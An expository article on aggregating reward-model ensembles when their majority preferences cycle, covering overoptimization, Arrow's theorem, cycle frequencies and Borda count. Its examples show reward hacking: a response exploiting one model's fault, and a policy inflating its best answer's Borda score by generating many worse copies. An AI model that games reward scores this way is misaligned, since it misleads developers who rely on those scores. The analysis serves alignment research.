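# Combining reward models when their majority ranking forms a cycle

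## Reward models, ensembles and majority cycles

A reward model is a machine-learning model that gives a piece of text a score meant to predict how much people would like it. Chatbot developers use reward models to improve a language model's answers, through a search or training procedure that favours high-scoring responses. Any single reward model makes mistakes, so developers often score each response with several and combine the results.

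Combining reward models can produce a majority cycle, a problem the Marquis de Condorcet described for elections in 1785. Three reward models can each rank three responses consistently, yet a majority can still prefer the first to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first. Majority voting then gives no best response, so another rule is needed. Social choice theory, the mathematical study of how to turn many rankings into one decision, offers several, and machine learning has added a few more. These rules choose different responses, and some of their choices hold up much better than others when training strongly optimizes the combined score.

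### From human comparisons to a score

Given a prompt, a language model produces each possible response with some probability. Researchers call this probability distribution the policy, a term from reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards. The response pool is the set of responses being compared for a prompt.

People find it hard to write down everything that makes a response good, and much easier to point at the better of two. The standard pipeline, which Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, set out in detail, therefore starts from pairwise choices. Annotators see two responses to the same prompt and pick one. A reward model r then learns to predict those picks through the Bradley–Terry formula:

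P(y preferred to y′) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(y) − r(y′))))

Two responses with equal scores each have a predicted 50% chance of being chosen. A one-point lead raises the higher-scoring response's predicted chance to about 73%, and a three-point lead raises it to about 95%. Training adjusts the reward model until the predicted probabilities fit the recorded choices as closely as possible.

The formula uses only the difference between two scores, so adding 100 to every score on a prompt leaves every prediction the same. This constant, called the offset, is arbitrary, so two reward models can agree completely about what people prefer and still give very different scores. The offset is harmless when one model is used alone, but it matters a good deal when scores from several models are added together.

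### Searching and training against the score

The simplest way to use a reward model is best-of-n selection, which draws n responses from the policy, scores them all, and returns the highest-scoring one. The policy does not change, and n alone sets the optimization pressure, meaning how strongly the procedure selects for high scores.

Reinforcement learning changes the policy itself, through many small updates that make high-scoring responses more likely. Left alone it can carry the policy a long way from sensible text, so developers usually add a penalty for distance. The distance is the Kullback–Leibler or KL divergence from the starting policy π₀ to the new policy π: draw responses from π, take the logarithm of π(y)/π₀(y) for each, and average. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. A policy that always returns one response, which the starting policy produced one time in a thousand,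 sits log 1,000 or about 6.9 nats away. The training objective is then to maximize

average of r(y) − β · KL(π‖π₀)

where β sets the strength of the penalty. The best possible policy under this objective has a closed form: it gives each response a probability proportional to π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β). With β at 1, a response that scores one point above another gains on it by a factor of 2.7. With β at 0.1 the factor is about 22,000. Small differences in score can thus become near-certainties in behaviour, which is why the choice of a combining rule deserves some care.

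Best-of-n has a KL divergence too, even though it trains nothing, because picking the winner of n draws amounts to sampling from a new distribution. Youssef Mroueh's *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) obtains it from a single integral. Replace each response's score by its rank u within the starting policy's output, as a fraction between 0 and 1. One draw has a uniform u. All n draws fall below u with probability uⁿ, so the best of them has density n·uⁿ⁻¹. Integrating n·uⁿ⁻¹ · log(n·uⁿ⁻¹) from 0 to 1 gives

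KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

This is 0.64 nats for n = 4, about 3.6 for n = 100, and about 8.2 for n = 10,000. Beyond small n, each tenfold increase in n adds about 2.3 nats.

The formula is only an upper bound, as Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, though many papers treat it as exact. Their counterexample has two equally likely responses, one better than the other. However large n is, the resulting policy can at most return the better response every time, which puts it log 2, or about 0.69 nats, from the starting policy, while the formula grows without limit. The error is at most 2n(n − 1)δ, where δ is the probability of the most likely response. For long free-form answers, δ is tiny and the formula is accurate at moderate n. For a toy pool of three equally likely responses, it fails even at small n, since the true value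 can never exceed log 3, or about 1.1 nats.

### Overoptimization

A reward model only approximates what people want. Optimizing hard enough against its score eventually lowers true quality even as the score keeps rising. Researchers call this overoptimization, a case of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

Plotting the effect requires knowing the true quality of many responses, and human judgments are expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the "gold" model, and treated its scores as the true quality. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the one with the higher score as preferred, and the researchers trained smaller proxy reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels.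 They then optimized against a proxy, by best-of-n or by reinforcement learning, and scored the resulting responses with the gold model. Most later experiments on reward ensembles copy this design.

The gold score rose and then fell. Gao and his co-authors fitted the gain from best-of-n with d(a − b·d) and the gain from reinforcement learning with d(a − b·log d), where d is the square root of the KL divergence and a and b are constants that depend on the proxy. The best-of-n curve is a parabola in d that peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to zero at four times the KL divergence of the peak. They chose the best-of-n form using data up to n = 1,000, and it still held when they tested it up to n = 60,000, a KL divergence of about 10 nats. Larger proxies and more training data both helped.

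Two of their side findings matter for interpreting later work. Reinforcement learning produced far more KL divergence than best-of-n for a similar gain, so KL measures optimization pressure reasonably well within one method but poorly across methods. In their runs, a KL penalty also acted like early stopping and gave no improvement at a given KL distance from the starting policy.

Gao and colleagues also asked what kind of error could make the gold score fall. Suppose a proxy equals the true reward plus independent, normally distributed noise. Selecting for a higher proxy score then raises both the true reward and the noise, in proportion to their variances, so the gold score grows more slowly than the proxy score but does not fall. They attribute the fall mostly to responses unlike anything in the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data,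 a proxy may keep rewarding length far past the point where it helps. This distinction matters for ensembles because averaging several models can remove noise that differs between them, but not an error they all share.

*Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) repeats the design at larger scale, with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, best-of-n up to 8,192, and between 600 and 300,000 training comparisons (M). The best gold score achievable by tuning n grew like the square root of log M, which rises only from about 2.5 to 3.6 over that five-hundredfold increase in data. For the smallest proxy, a plain log M fits almost as well (R² of 0.990 against 0.992), so the exact shape of the growth is less certain than its slowness.

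Their theory explains why, in a simplified model where true rewards are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ. No policy can gain more than

σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where K is the KL budget and p the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K passes roughly log(pM), the comparisons contain no information to justify going further. The bound holds however one turns the comparisons into a score. An ensemble trained on the same M comparisons therefore sits under the same ceiling as a single model, and the most it can do is get closer to it.

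### Two readings of an ensemble

A larger reward model requires a larger pretrained language model to start from, whereas an ensemble needs only several rounds of fine-tuning on the one already at hand. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) made this argument in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* and found that ensembles did reduce overoptimization. The hope is that when one member scores a response too highly, the others will not.

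Their five members shared a pretrained model, the training data and all settings, and differed only in the random seed, which set the initial weights of the scoring layer and the order of the examples. Any disagreement among such members comes from randomness in training. On this reading, there is one true reward, each member estimates it with some uncertainty, and a spread in the scores suggests that the estimate is poor.

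In other ensembles, the members disagree because they represent different people or criteria. A developer might train one reward model per group of annotators, train one for accuracy and another for kindness, or sample whole preference orders from a learned distribution over what different people want. If two such members rank a pair of responses differently, both may be right about the people or criterion they represent. The spread between them doesn't measure uncertainty about the true reward, because no single true reward underlies them all.

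It is often impossible to tell from the data alone which reading applies. Coste and colleagues noted that human annotators typically agree with each other only 60 to 75% of the time, and simulated this by flipping a quarter of the labels at random, which treats disagreement as noise. Halpern and colleagues objected to this practice of treating annotators as interchangeable, since on many questions people's views of good behaviour differ by background and culture. Dai and Fleisig (2024) similarly complained in *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF* that researchers on human feedback have studied almost entirely how to generalize preferences to new outputs, and hardly at all how to aggregate them when evaluators disagree.

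The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* describes two results from Condorcet's essay, one for each reading. The first reading fits his jury theorem. If jurors judge a question of fact independently, and each is right with the same probability above one half, a majority is right more often than any single juror, and nearly always right when the jury is large. Three independent reward models that each pick the better response 70% of the time would reach 78% by majority vote. But models that share a base model and a dataset are not independent, because they share many of their errors, and voting does not correct shared errors. The second reading, where the preferences really differ, is a more natural fit for Condorcet's paradox, the majority cycle.

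A cycle can occur in either case, though, and it means something different in each. If there is one true reward, it ranks the responses, so a cycle proves that at least one of the majorities is wrong. If the members stand for different people, every majority in the cycle may accurately reflect what most of those people prefer.

### A majority cycle

Take three reward models, R1, R2 and R3, and three responses to one prompt.

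| Response | R1 | R2 | R3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 1 | 8 |
| B | 3 | 6 | 4 |
| C | 2 | 3 | 9 |

R1 ranks the responses A, B, C from best to worst, R2 ranks them B, C, A, and R3 ranks them C, A, B. A majority prefers one response to another when more than half of the models score it higher. A beats B (R1 and R3 agree), B beats C (R1 and R2 agree), and C beats A (R2 and R3 agree), each by two to one.

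This loop is a Condorcet cycle. A Condorcet winner is a response that beats every other response in a one-on-one majority vote, and there is none here because each response loses once. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) uses the same three rankings to introduce the paradox of voting.

The cycle causes problems for any search that compares responses in pairs. Suppose a program keeps a current best response and replaces it whenever a majority prefers the new one. If it compares A and B first, it keeps A and then replaces it with C. If it compares B and C first, it keeps B and then replaces it with A. If it compares C and A first, it keeps C and then replaces it with B. The last response sampled always wins, so the outcome depends only on the sampling order.

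In one respect, voting theory suits an ensemble of reward models better than it suits human feedback, because reward models can rank every response in any pool they are given. As Dai and Fleisig pointed out, an election has a fixed list of candidates and may assume that every voter ranks them all, while human evaluators see a few samples from an effectively endless space of responses. Even with reward models, though, the pool is not fixed, since it changes with every new sample and every update to the policy.

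### Arrow's theorem

In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that, with more than two alternatives, no procedure for combining individual rankings into a collective ranking satisfies five conditions most people would ask for. In their modern form, the first condition is that the procedure must accept any combination of individual rankings. Second, it must always return an ordering from better to worse, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle. Third, if every individual strictly prefers x to y, the collective ranking must as well. Fourth, no individual may be a dictator, whose strict preferences always prevail. The fifth condition, independence of irrelevant alternatives, is that the collective ranking of x against y must depend only on how each individual ranks x against y. This result is known as Arrow's theorem.

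Majority comparison meets every condition except the second, because it sometimes returns a cycle instead of an ordering. It satisfies independence because it compares two responses using only the models' rankings of those two. A rule that always gives an ordering must violate some other condition, very often independence. This matters in practice because response pools change, and a rule without independence can reverse its ranking of A and B only because the models now rank a third response differently, even if nobody intends to use that response.

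Arrow's theorem covers only procedures that use rankings alone. Reward models also give the size of each preference, so they seem well suited to avoiding the theorem. *A voting theory primer for rationalists* calls methods that use this information "rated", and they fall outside Arrow's framework. Arrow left this information out on purpose. He thought it made no sense to add one person's utility to another's, because nothing determines how much weight each should get.

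His worry applies concretely to reward models. Each model's offset is arbitrary, so an 8 from R3 and a 6 from R1 have no common zero. Differences are easier to compare if all three models estimate one true reward, because a two-point gap then predicts the same odds in each. If the models represent different people, comparing even differences is questionable, because a Bradley–Terry gap measures how reliably a group picks one response over another, not how much the group cares.

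### A response that exploits one model

The example also includes a fourth response, E, which R1 scores 20 and the other two score 0. E is a bad response that triggers a fault in R1. By the Bradley–Terry formula, R1's 14-point gap between E and A gives odds of about 1.2 million to one that people would choose E over A. R2 and R3 both rank E last, so A, B and C each beat it by two votes to one.

Stronger optimization makes a response like E more likely to surface. Suppose the starting policy writes E once in a thousand tries. Best-of-10 against R1 alone would return E about 1% of the time, which a developer could easily miss. Best-of-1,000 would return it 63% of the time, because E is more likely to appear in a larger sample, not because R1 is any worse.

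Majority voting ranks E last, because E loses every contest, but it can't choose among A, B and C, which still form a cycle after E is added. Rules that can choose have to use more than the majority verdict on each pair, such as a response's rank in the whole pool, its average score, its lowest score, its shortfall from each model's favourite, or a lottery. Each of A, B and C wins under at least one of these rules, but some of the rules switch to E when it joins the pool.

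## How often majority cycles occur

The example above uses three rankings chosen to produce a cycle. How much a developer should worry depends on how often real scorers produce one. Social choice theorists have spent decades studying how often cycles occur, mostly in elections, where many voters rank a few candidates. A reward ensemble instead has three or five scorers ranking as many responses as the policy can write.

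*On likelihood of a Condorcet winner* (2025) contrasts two cases in which voters rank candidates at random. The chance of a Condorcet winner approaches a value between 0 and 1 as the number of voters grows and the candidates stay fixed, but it falls to zero as the number of candidates grows and the voters stay fixed.

### Three random rankings of three responses

Suppose three models each rank A, B and C at random, independently and without ties. Each model has six possible rankings, so there are 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 equally likely combinations.

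In a cycle where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each win needs votes from at least two of the three models, which makes at least six votes in all. Each model can contribute at most two, because a ranking that included all three wins would be circular. Every model must therefore contribute exactly two. Only three rankings do so: A-B-C, which lacks the vote for C over A; B-C-A, which lacks A over B; and C-A-B, which lacks B over C. Each win can lack only one vote, so each model must have a different one of these rankings. The rankings can be assigned to the models in six ways, and there are six more ways to produce the cycle in the other direction, so the chance of a cycle is 12/216, or 5.6%.

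The same counting shows that when three models cycle over three responses, every majority in the loop is two to one.

In *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (accepted by the *Annals of Statistics*), Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) report a similar figure, but for a different quantity. They simulated every way of dividing a large population among the six rankings and found that about 6% of the divisions gave a cycle.

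Cycles can be more common than they are with random rankings. Sauermann (2022), in *On the probability of a Condorcet winner*, worked out the lowest possible chance of a winner when scorers draw their rankings independently from the same distribution. For three scorers and three responses it is 7/9, so a cycle can occur up to 22% of the time. The distribution that reaches this limit gives a third of its weight to each of A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, the rankings of R1, R2 and R3 in the example. A developer who samples three preference orders from a learned distribution like this would see cycles four times as often as with random rankings, and a sample of a hundred or so orders would almost always produce a cycle. Scorers that all have the same ranking never produce one.

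### What a cycle rules out

Liu and colleagues also asked when a single reward function can reproduce the majority's preferences. They require only that whenever a majority prefers one response to another, the preferred response has the higher reward, by any amount. If no pair is tied, such a reward function exists exactly when there is no Condorcet cycle.

If every response has a higher reward than the responses it beats, there can be no cycle, because rewards cannot keep falling around a loop and return to where they started. Conversely, suppose there is no cycle. Starting from any response, we can keep moving to one that beats it. The pool is finite and revisiting a response would mean a cycle, so we must eventually reach an unbeaten response. We give that response the highest reward, remove it, and repeat with the rest.

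When there is a cycle, any aggregation rule that gives each response one number, such as Borda count, the mean or the minimum, has to overrule at least one majority.

A second result is that any cycle, however long, contains a cycle of three responses. In a longer cycle, y₁ beats y₂, y₂ beats y₃, and so on back to y₁. If y₃ beats y₁, the first three responses form a cycle. If y₁ beats y₃, removing y₂ leaves a cycle that is one response shorter. Repeating this eventually leaves a cycle of three, so a program can detect whether any cycle exists by checking every triple.

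A pool can have a Condorcet winner even if it contains a cycle, although a pool without a winner always contains one. If the example's pool also contained a response that all three models scored 10, that response would beat A, B, C and E, and the cycle among A, B and C would no longer matter. For picking one response, the chance of a winner is therefore more useful to know than the chance of a cycle.

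### Few scorers, many responses

Sixteen responses contain 560 different triples. With three random rankings, each triple has a 1 in 18 chance of cycling, so the expected number of cycles is about 31. Dividing n responses into triples that share no responses gives a lower bound on the chance of at least one cycle. These triples cycle independently, so the probability of no cycle at all is at most 17/18 raised to the number of triples. With 1,000 responses, which form 333 such triples, that probability is less than one in 100 million. Liu and colleagues proved more generally that, for three or more scorers with random rankings, the chance of avoiding a cycle shrinks exponentially in n.

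Condorcet winners disappear more slowly. With m scorers, their probability falls roughly as

n^(1 − m/⌈m/2⌉)

where ⌈m/2⌉ is m/2 rounded up. A rough argument shows where the exponent comes from when m = 3. A response wins only if no other response ranks above it on two of the three models. Suppose it sits in the top fraction x of the pool on each model. About 3nx² other responses will then beat it on some pair of models, and this number has to be around one or lower, so x can be no larger than about n^(−1/2). A given response is in the top fraction x on all three models with probability x³, or n^(−3/2). There are n responses that might manage it, which gives n^(−1/2).

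| Scorers | Rate | n = 16 | n = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | n^(−1/2) | 25% | 3% |
| 5 | n^(−2/3) | 16% | 1% |

These figures are only orders of magnitude because the rate leaves out a constant factor. For three scorers with random rankings, Sauermann gives the constant as about 2.78, which raises the chance of a Condorcet winner at n = 1,000 to about 9%. The approximation is still poor at n = 16, where summing the exact probabilities gives 57%. So with three random scorers, a best-of-16 search would find a Condorcet winner more often than not, but a best-of-1,000 search usually would not.

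Adding scorers makes a winner less likely here only because the rankings are random. Under the conditions of Condorcet's jury theorem, adding scorers while keeping the same candidates would eventually make a winner almost certain.

Liu and colleagues extended both results to the Luce model, in which some responses are better than others. Every response i has a positive weight λᵢ. Each scorer builds its ranking from the top, at each step drawing one of the remaining responses with probability proportional to that response's weight. Response i then ranks above response j with probability λᵢ/(λᵢ + λⱼ), which is the Bradley–Terry formula with log λᵢ as the reward. If all weights stay between fixed positive bounds as n grows, cycles still become near-certain, and the chance of a winner still falls to zero at the same rate, apart from logarithmic factors. With five scorers, that chance still tends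 to zero even if one of them ranks the responses arbitrarily.

These theorems are about very large pools. For three scorers, equal weights and n = 1,000, the explicit upper bound on the probability of a winner exceeds one million, so it places no limit on that probability. The paper's simulations are more informative at realistic sizes, and their results followed the predicted rate in pools of 100 to 400 responses. But they gave extra weight to only one response, and never more than 1.65 times the weight of the others, so they provide little evidence about prompts where some answers are plainly better.

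### Why an ensemble should cycle less than random rankings

Both models of ranking assume that scorers rank independently. Ensemble members that share a base model and training data should agree far more often than random rankings, which agree on half of all pairs.

Even modestly accurate scorers produce cycles less often than random ones. Suppose three independent scorers each rank the best of three responses above the middle one 70% of the time, and the middle one above the worst equally often. Under the Luce model, their majority ranking would cycle 1.7% of the time, less than a third of the random rate. Shared errors would usually lower the rate further, because scorers that make the same mistakes tend to produce the same ranking.

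The best evidence on shared errors comes from LLM judges, which are language models prompted to evaluate text, rather than from trained reward models. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.39 between the errors of nine judges. Shared item difficulty alone would produce a correlation of only about 0.06. A majority vote of the nine was right 72% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same quality should have reached about 94%. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time. Majority rankings from correlated scorers will therefore seldom form cycles, but the absence of a cycle is poor evidence that the majority is right.

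Cycles may not be negligible in practice, for two reasons. Search and training concentrate on the best-scoring responses, which are often close in quality, and scorers disagree most about such responses. Reward models also agree less about a policy's outputs as training proceeds. If there is one true reward and the responses in a cycle are nearly equal on it, choosing the wrong one loses little reward. But when the scorers represent different people, the choice can matter even between responses that tie on average, because each group can strongly prefer a different one.

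### Cycles within a single judge

Most published cycle rates measure how often a single judge's preferences form a cycle. This can happen when an LLM judge compares two responses at a time, but not when a reward model assigns each response a number. These rates therefore cannot be used to estimate how often an ensemble's majority ranking forms a cycle.

In *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* (Gupta and Kumar, 2026), four LLM judges compared every pair among eight summaries of each of 30 documents, judging each pair three times. On coherence, between 0.8% and 4.1% of triples of summaries formed a cycle, depending on the judge. A judge that chose at random would produce cycles in 25% of triples on average, because two of the eight possible outcomes for a triple are cycles.

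The rate per triple was low, but eight summaries make 56 triples, so many documents contained at least one cycle. On coherence, between 33% and 50% of documents did, and on fluency the figure reached 67% for one judge. The cycles were also concentrated in some documents, with Mistral-Small averaging 2.3 per document even though half of its documents had none and the worst had 17. Gupta and Kumar found that cycles typically occurred in documents whose summaries differed only subtly in quality.

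Rates were higher on long answers to open-ended questions. In *LFQA-HP-1M*, a dataset of 1.3 million human comparisons of such answers, Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury (2026) tested three judges on triples of answers to the same question. They ran each comparison three times and took the majority verdict. GPT-4o violated transitivity in 4.7% of cases, Llama-4 in 12.2% and Gemini-2.5 in 15.3%. These rates exclude triples in which one answer had already won two comparisons, since no cycle was then possible. They are therefore higher than they would be as a share of all triples, and are not directly comparable with Gupta and Kumar's.

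Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) propose in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* that a single model's contradictory answers can behave like votes from several consistent rankings, whereas many researchers treat the contradictions as noise around one ranking. If a model followed each of the example's three rankings a third of the time, it would prefer A to B in two-thirds of its answers, and likewise B to C and C to A.

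The researchers tested seven openly available models on four tasks with 50 items each: which of two jokes is funnier, whom a self-driving car should sacrifice, which city has more people, and which isotope has the longer half-life. They counted violations of strong stochastic transitivity, a broader category than majority cycles. Strong stochastic transitivity requires that if i usually beats j and j usually beats k, then i beats k at least as often as the higher of those two rates. If i beats j 70% of the time, j beats k 70% of the time, and i beats k only 60% of the time, that is a violation but not a cycle. The models had more violations than a single ranking with independent noise could explain, even when the researchers held the wording of the prompt and the order of the options fixed.

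The researchers then fitted a mixture of Bradley–Terry models, in which each answer either follows one of up to five rankings or, with some probability, is a coin flip. In most cases, the mixture predicted held-out comparisons at least as well as a single ranking did. The effective number of rankings ranged from 1.0 to 4.9. Some of the disagreement between rankings concerned facts rather than values. For example, DeepSeek-R1 14B placed Denver third among the 50 cities in two of its rankings and 41st in its main one. Both readings of an ensemble can therefore apply to the rankings within one model.

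A mixture of rankings doesn't explain every case. Gemma 3 12B needed only one ranking for jokes, cities and isotopes, yet its answers on all three failed the test for a single ranking with independent noise. Chawla and colleagues also acknowledge that errors correlated across items could look like several rankings. Their results show that a mixture often describes the answers well, but not that the model contains several rankings.

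### Cycles that depend on how finely a model distinguishes responses

The number of cycles also depends on which responses count as different. A typical reward model turns a response into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and computes the score from that list. Two responses with the same embedding therefore receive the same score.

Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, show how a coarse embedding can hide a cycle among the people whose preferences a reward model learns. In their example, two-thirds of people prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. A coarse embedding merges A and C. Two-thirds prefer A to B but only one-third prefer C to B, so the merged response averages 50% against B, which hides the cycle. A finer embedding separates all three responses. To match the preferences, the reward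 model then needs a gap of log 2 between the responses in each pair. No single score can do this, because the three gaps would add up to 3 log 2, or about 2.1, and a score's gaps around a loop must add up to zero.

Dong and colleagues split a reward model's excess loss, which is how much worse it fits than the true preference probabilities would, into two parts. Embedding loss comes from treating different responses as the same. Agreement cost comes from preferences that no single score can reproduce. In the three-response example, the best available reward predicts 50% for every pair under either embedding, so refining the embedding turns embedding loss into agreement cost without changing the total.

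On the Jester joke ratings, a set of sushi rankings and the MT-Bench chatbot comparisons, embedding loss fell and agreement cost rose as the embedding gained dimensions. Total loss was reportedly often lowest at an intermediate size. But a finer embedding can always copy a coarser one by giving the merged responses equal scores, so any increase in total loss must come from how the scores were fitted or restricted.

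The proof shows only that a lower bound on the frequency of cycles rises with finer embeddings, and the frequency itself may not always rise. For the real datasets, Dong and colleagues report the two losses but no counts of cycles. Ensembles built on larger base models, which separate responses more finely, would plausibly expose more cycles, but Dong and colleagues did not test ensembles.

### Cycles between scorers

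Far fewer studies have counted cycles between different scorers. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) reports one such count, based on benchmark results for language models on the 57 subjects of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. The voters were metrics such as accuracy, running time and output length, and the candidates were the language models. For each subject, the researchers checked whether any three of six metrics produced a cycle among three models. They found at least one cycle in 51 of the 57 subjects.

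It is easy to read too much into that figure, because a subject counted toward it if any of the 20 sets of metrics produced even one cycle, however many triples of models had none. Accuracy and speed also often conflict, so these metrics are far more likely to disagree than reward models trained on the same comparisons. The closest parallel is an ensemble whose reward models score different criteria. Researchers have also constructed cyclic cases from HelpSteer, a dataset of responses rated on several qualities, but those cases can't be used to estimate how often cycles arise naturally.

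No published study appears to have counted majority cycles among the members of a reward ensemble. The experiment would take little extra computation, since ensemble members already score every response they compare. A developer could take 16 responses to each of several thousand prompts, record how many of the 560 possible triples form a cycle, and check how often one response beats each of the other 15. Repeating the count on responses from the policy before and after training would show whether optimization makes cycles more common.

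## Borda count: choosing by average rank

In the 18th century, Jean-Charles de Borda proposed deciding elections by adding up ranks. With n responses, each reward model gives n − 1 points to the response it ranks first, n − 2 to the second, and so on down to 0 for the last. A response's Borda score is its total over all the models, and the response with the highest score wins.

Each model gives a response one point for every other response it ranks lower, so the Borda score over m models counts the one-on-one contests that the response wins, out of m(n − 1). Dividing the score by m(n − 1) gives the response's win rate, which is its chance of beating a random opponent according to a random model. This doesn't change the order of the responses. Halpern and colleagues use the win rate, which also works for pools too large to list, because the opponent can be drawn from any distribution over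 responses. Ties count as half a win.

Borda count gives each response a single number, so it can produce ties but never a cycle. In the running example, A, B and C each come first once, second once and last once, so they tie with 3 points and a win rate of one half each. No rule that uses only ranks and treats all models and all responses alike can break this tie. Renaming A as B, B as C and C as A gives the same three rankings, so the ranks don't distinguish one response from another.

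### How a worse copy of B makes B win

Suppose the policy also produces D, which R1 scores 2.5, R2 scores 5 and R3 scores 3.5. D is a slightly worse copy of B, and all three models rank it just below B.

| Response | R1 | R2 | R3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 0 | 2 | 5 |
| B | 2 | 3 | 1 | 6 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| D | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 |

B now wins with 6 points to A's 5, although no model has changed its ranking of A, B and C. Adding D helps B most because B beats D on all three models, while A beats D on two and C on one. With only A and B in the pool, A would win 2 points to 1. Adding C makes them tie, and then adding D puts B ahead. Arrow's independence condition forbids this dependence on third responses.

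More copies strengthen the effect. With k copies ranked just below B on every model, B has 3k + 3 points, A has 2k + 3 and C has k + 3, out of a possible 3(k + 2). With ten copies, B's win rate is 92%, compared with 64% for A and 36% for C. With four or more copies, the highest-ranked copy also outranks A, although two of the three models prefer A to that copy.

The copies help B only because they are worse than B. If D tied with B on every model, B and D would have 4.5 points each and A would win with 5. So a policy can raise the score of its best version of an answer, without improving it, by also producing many clumsy versions. Each clumsy version adds a contest that the best one wins on every model.

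Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy by Procaccia and co-authors that gives less weight to responses in crowded parts of the pool. Each response's weight is the share of the response space that lies closer to it than to any other response in the pool. The proof that this works assumes that preferences change smoothly, so that people split almost evenly between two nearly identical responses. Ranks from a reward model don't change smoothly, because a model that scores B 3.001 and D 3.000 ranks B higher every time. If B and D each had half the weight of A or C, B would still lead with a weighted win rate of 58%, against 50% for both A and C (counting each response's comparison with itself as half a win). Replacing each win or loss with the Bradley–Terry probability of a win would make the comparisons smooth again.

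### How much one model can contribute

E, the bad response that R1 scores 20 and the others score 0, does poorly under Borda count. In a pool with A, B and C, it gets 3 points from R1 and none from R2 or R3, while A, B and C get 5 each. Its total would still be 3 if R1 scored it 7 or 20,000. In an ensemble of m models, a response that one model ranks first and all the others rank last has a win rate of 1/m. The average win rate in any pool is one half, so with three or more models, such a response can't have the highest Borda score.

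This protection depends on the other models ranking the bad response low. If R2 and R3 placed E in the middle of a large pool, its win rate would be about two-thirds. If all three models shared the error and ranked E first, it would win.

Ignoring large scores can also be a mistake when they reflect a real need. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) gives the hypothetical example of a chatbot that helps students apply to college. Most of its users come from high-income families and would slightly prefer not to read about Pell Grants, a US aid programme for low-income students. For the low-income minority, the information may decide whether they can afford college. With only these two responses to rank, Borda count follows the majority and leaves the grants out, whereas averaging the benefits would favour mentioning them.

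The same paper shows that Borda count amounts to replacing each score with its percentile among that scorer's scores and averaging the percentiles. If a scorer's scores are roughly normally distributed, percentiles hardly change as scores move further into either extreme, so very high and very low scores count for less than they would in a plain average.

### Why ordinary reward training produces a Borda ranking

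A developer who trains a reward model with the Bradley–Terry method may be using Borda count without intending to. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that this training ranks responses by Borda score when people's preferences differ and the model's input doesn't identify whose preference each comparison records.

Let p(a, b) be the share of people who prefer response a to response b, and let σ(x) be the Bradley–Terry probability for a score gap of x. Training minimizes the average of −log σ(r(winner) − r(loser)). At the minimum, the derivative with respect to each response's score is zero, which gives

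average over b of σ(r(a) − r(b)) = average over b of p(a, b)

The left side is the win rate that the reward model predicts for a, and the right side is a's actual win rate, which is its Borda score. (Both averages count a's comparison with itself as one half.) Let f(t) be the predicted win rate of a response with score t. This function is the same for every response and always increases with t. Since a's Borda score equals f(r(a)), ranking responses by reward gives the same order as ranking them by Borda score.

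The proof needs several conditions:

- The comparisons cover all pairs equally, or both responses in each pair come from one fixed distribution, which then serves as the Borda pool.
- There is unlimited data.
- Each response can take any score, whatever the other scores are.
- The loss has a finite minimum. It has none if, for example, everyone prefers one response to all the others, because raising that response's score always reduces the loss. Adding a small penalty on squared scores solves this without affecting the theorem.

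According to Halpern and colleagues, the proof's central equation comes from the mathematician Ernst Zermelo, and several others later rediscovered it.

Suppose three equally large groups of people rank responses as R1, R2 and R3 do, and a developer trains one reward model on all their comparisons. If the data includes only A, B and C, the three responses get equal scores, but adding D puts B first, about 0.36 points above A. The reward model then predicts that 59% of people prefer B to A, although two-thirds prefer A. Training a policy on this reward with β at 0.1 would multiply B's probability relative to A's by about 35.

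Siththaranjan and colleagues checked the theorem on an artificial problem in which the alternatives were numbers from 0 to 1. Everyone valued an alternative below 0.8 at the number itself. From 0.8 upwards, half the people valued it at twice the number and half at zero. The average value therefore rises steadily across the whole range, but the Borda score drops from about 0.9 to 0.45 at 0.8, because half the people now rank the alternative at the bottom. The learned reward closely followed the Borda score rather than the average.

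They also trained reward models on human preference data about chatbot answers, in which half the labels were for helpfulness and half for harmlessness. They tested these models on 187 pairs, each containing a safe answer and a harmful one obtained with a manipulative prompt. The model trained only on helpfulness labels rated the harmful answer higher in 52% of pairs, the one trained only on harmlessness labels in 4%, and the one trained on both in 25%. The 25% figure is consistent with Borda count, but many other ways of combining the two criteria would also give a result between 4% and 52%.

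Borda count also rewards people who misstate their preferences. In the example with D, the group behind R1 wants A to win. If its members claimed to prefer D to B, B would drop to 5 points and tie with A.

### Passing over a Condorcet winner

The standard objection to Borda count is that it can reject a response that beats every other by majority. Suppose three of five reward models rank X, Y, Z and the other two rank Y, Z, X. A majority of the models rank X first, so it is the Condorcet winner. But X gets 6 points, Y 7 and Z 2, so Y wins. Z helps Y just as D helped B, because all five models rank Z below Y but only three rank it below X.

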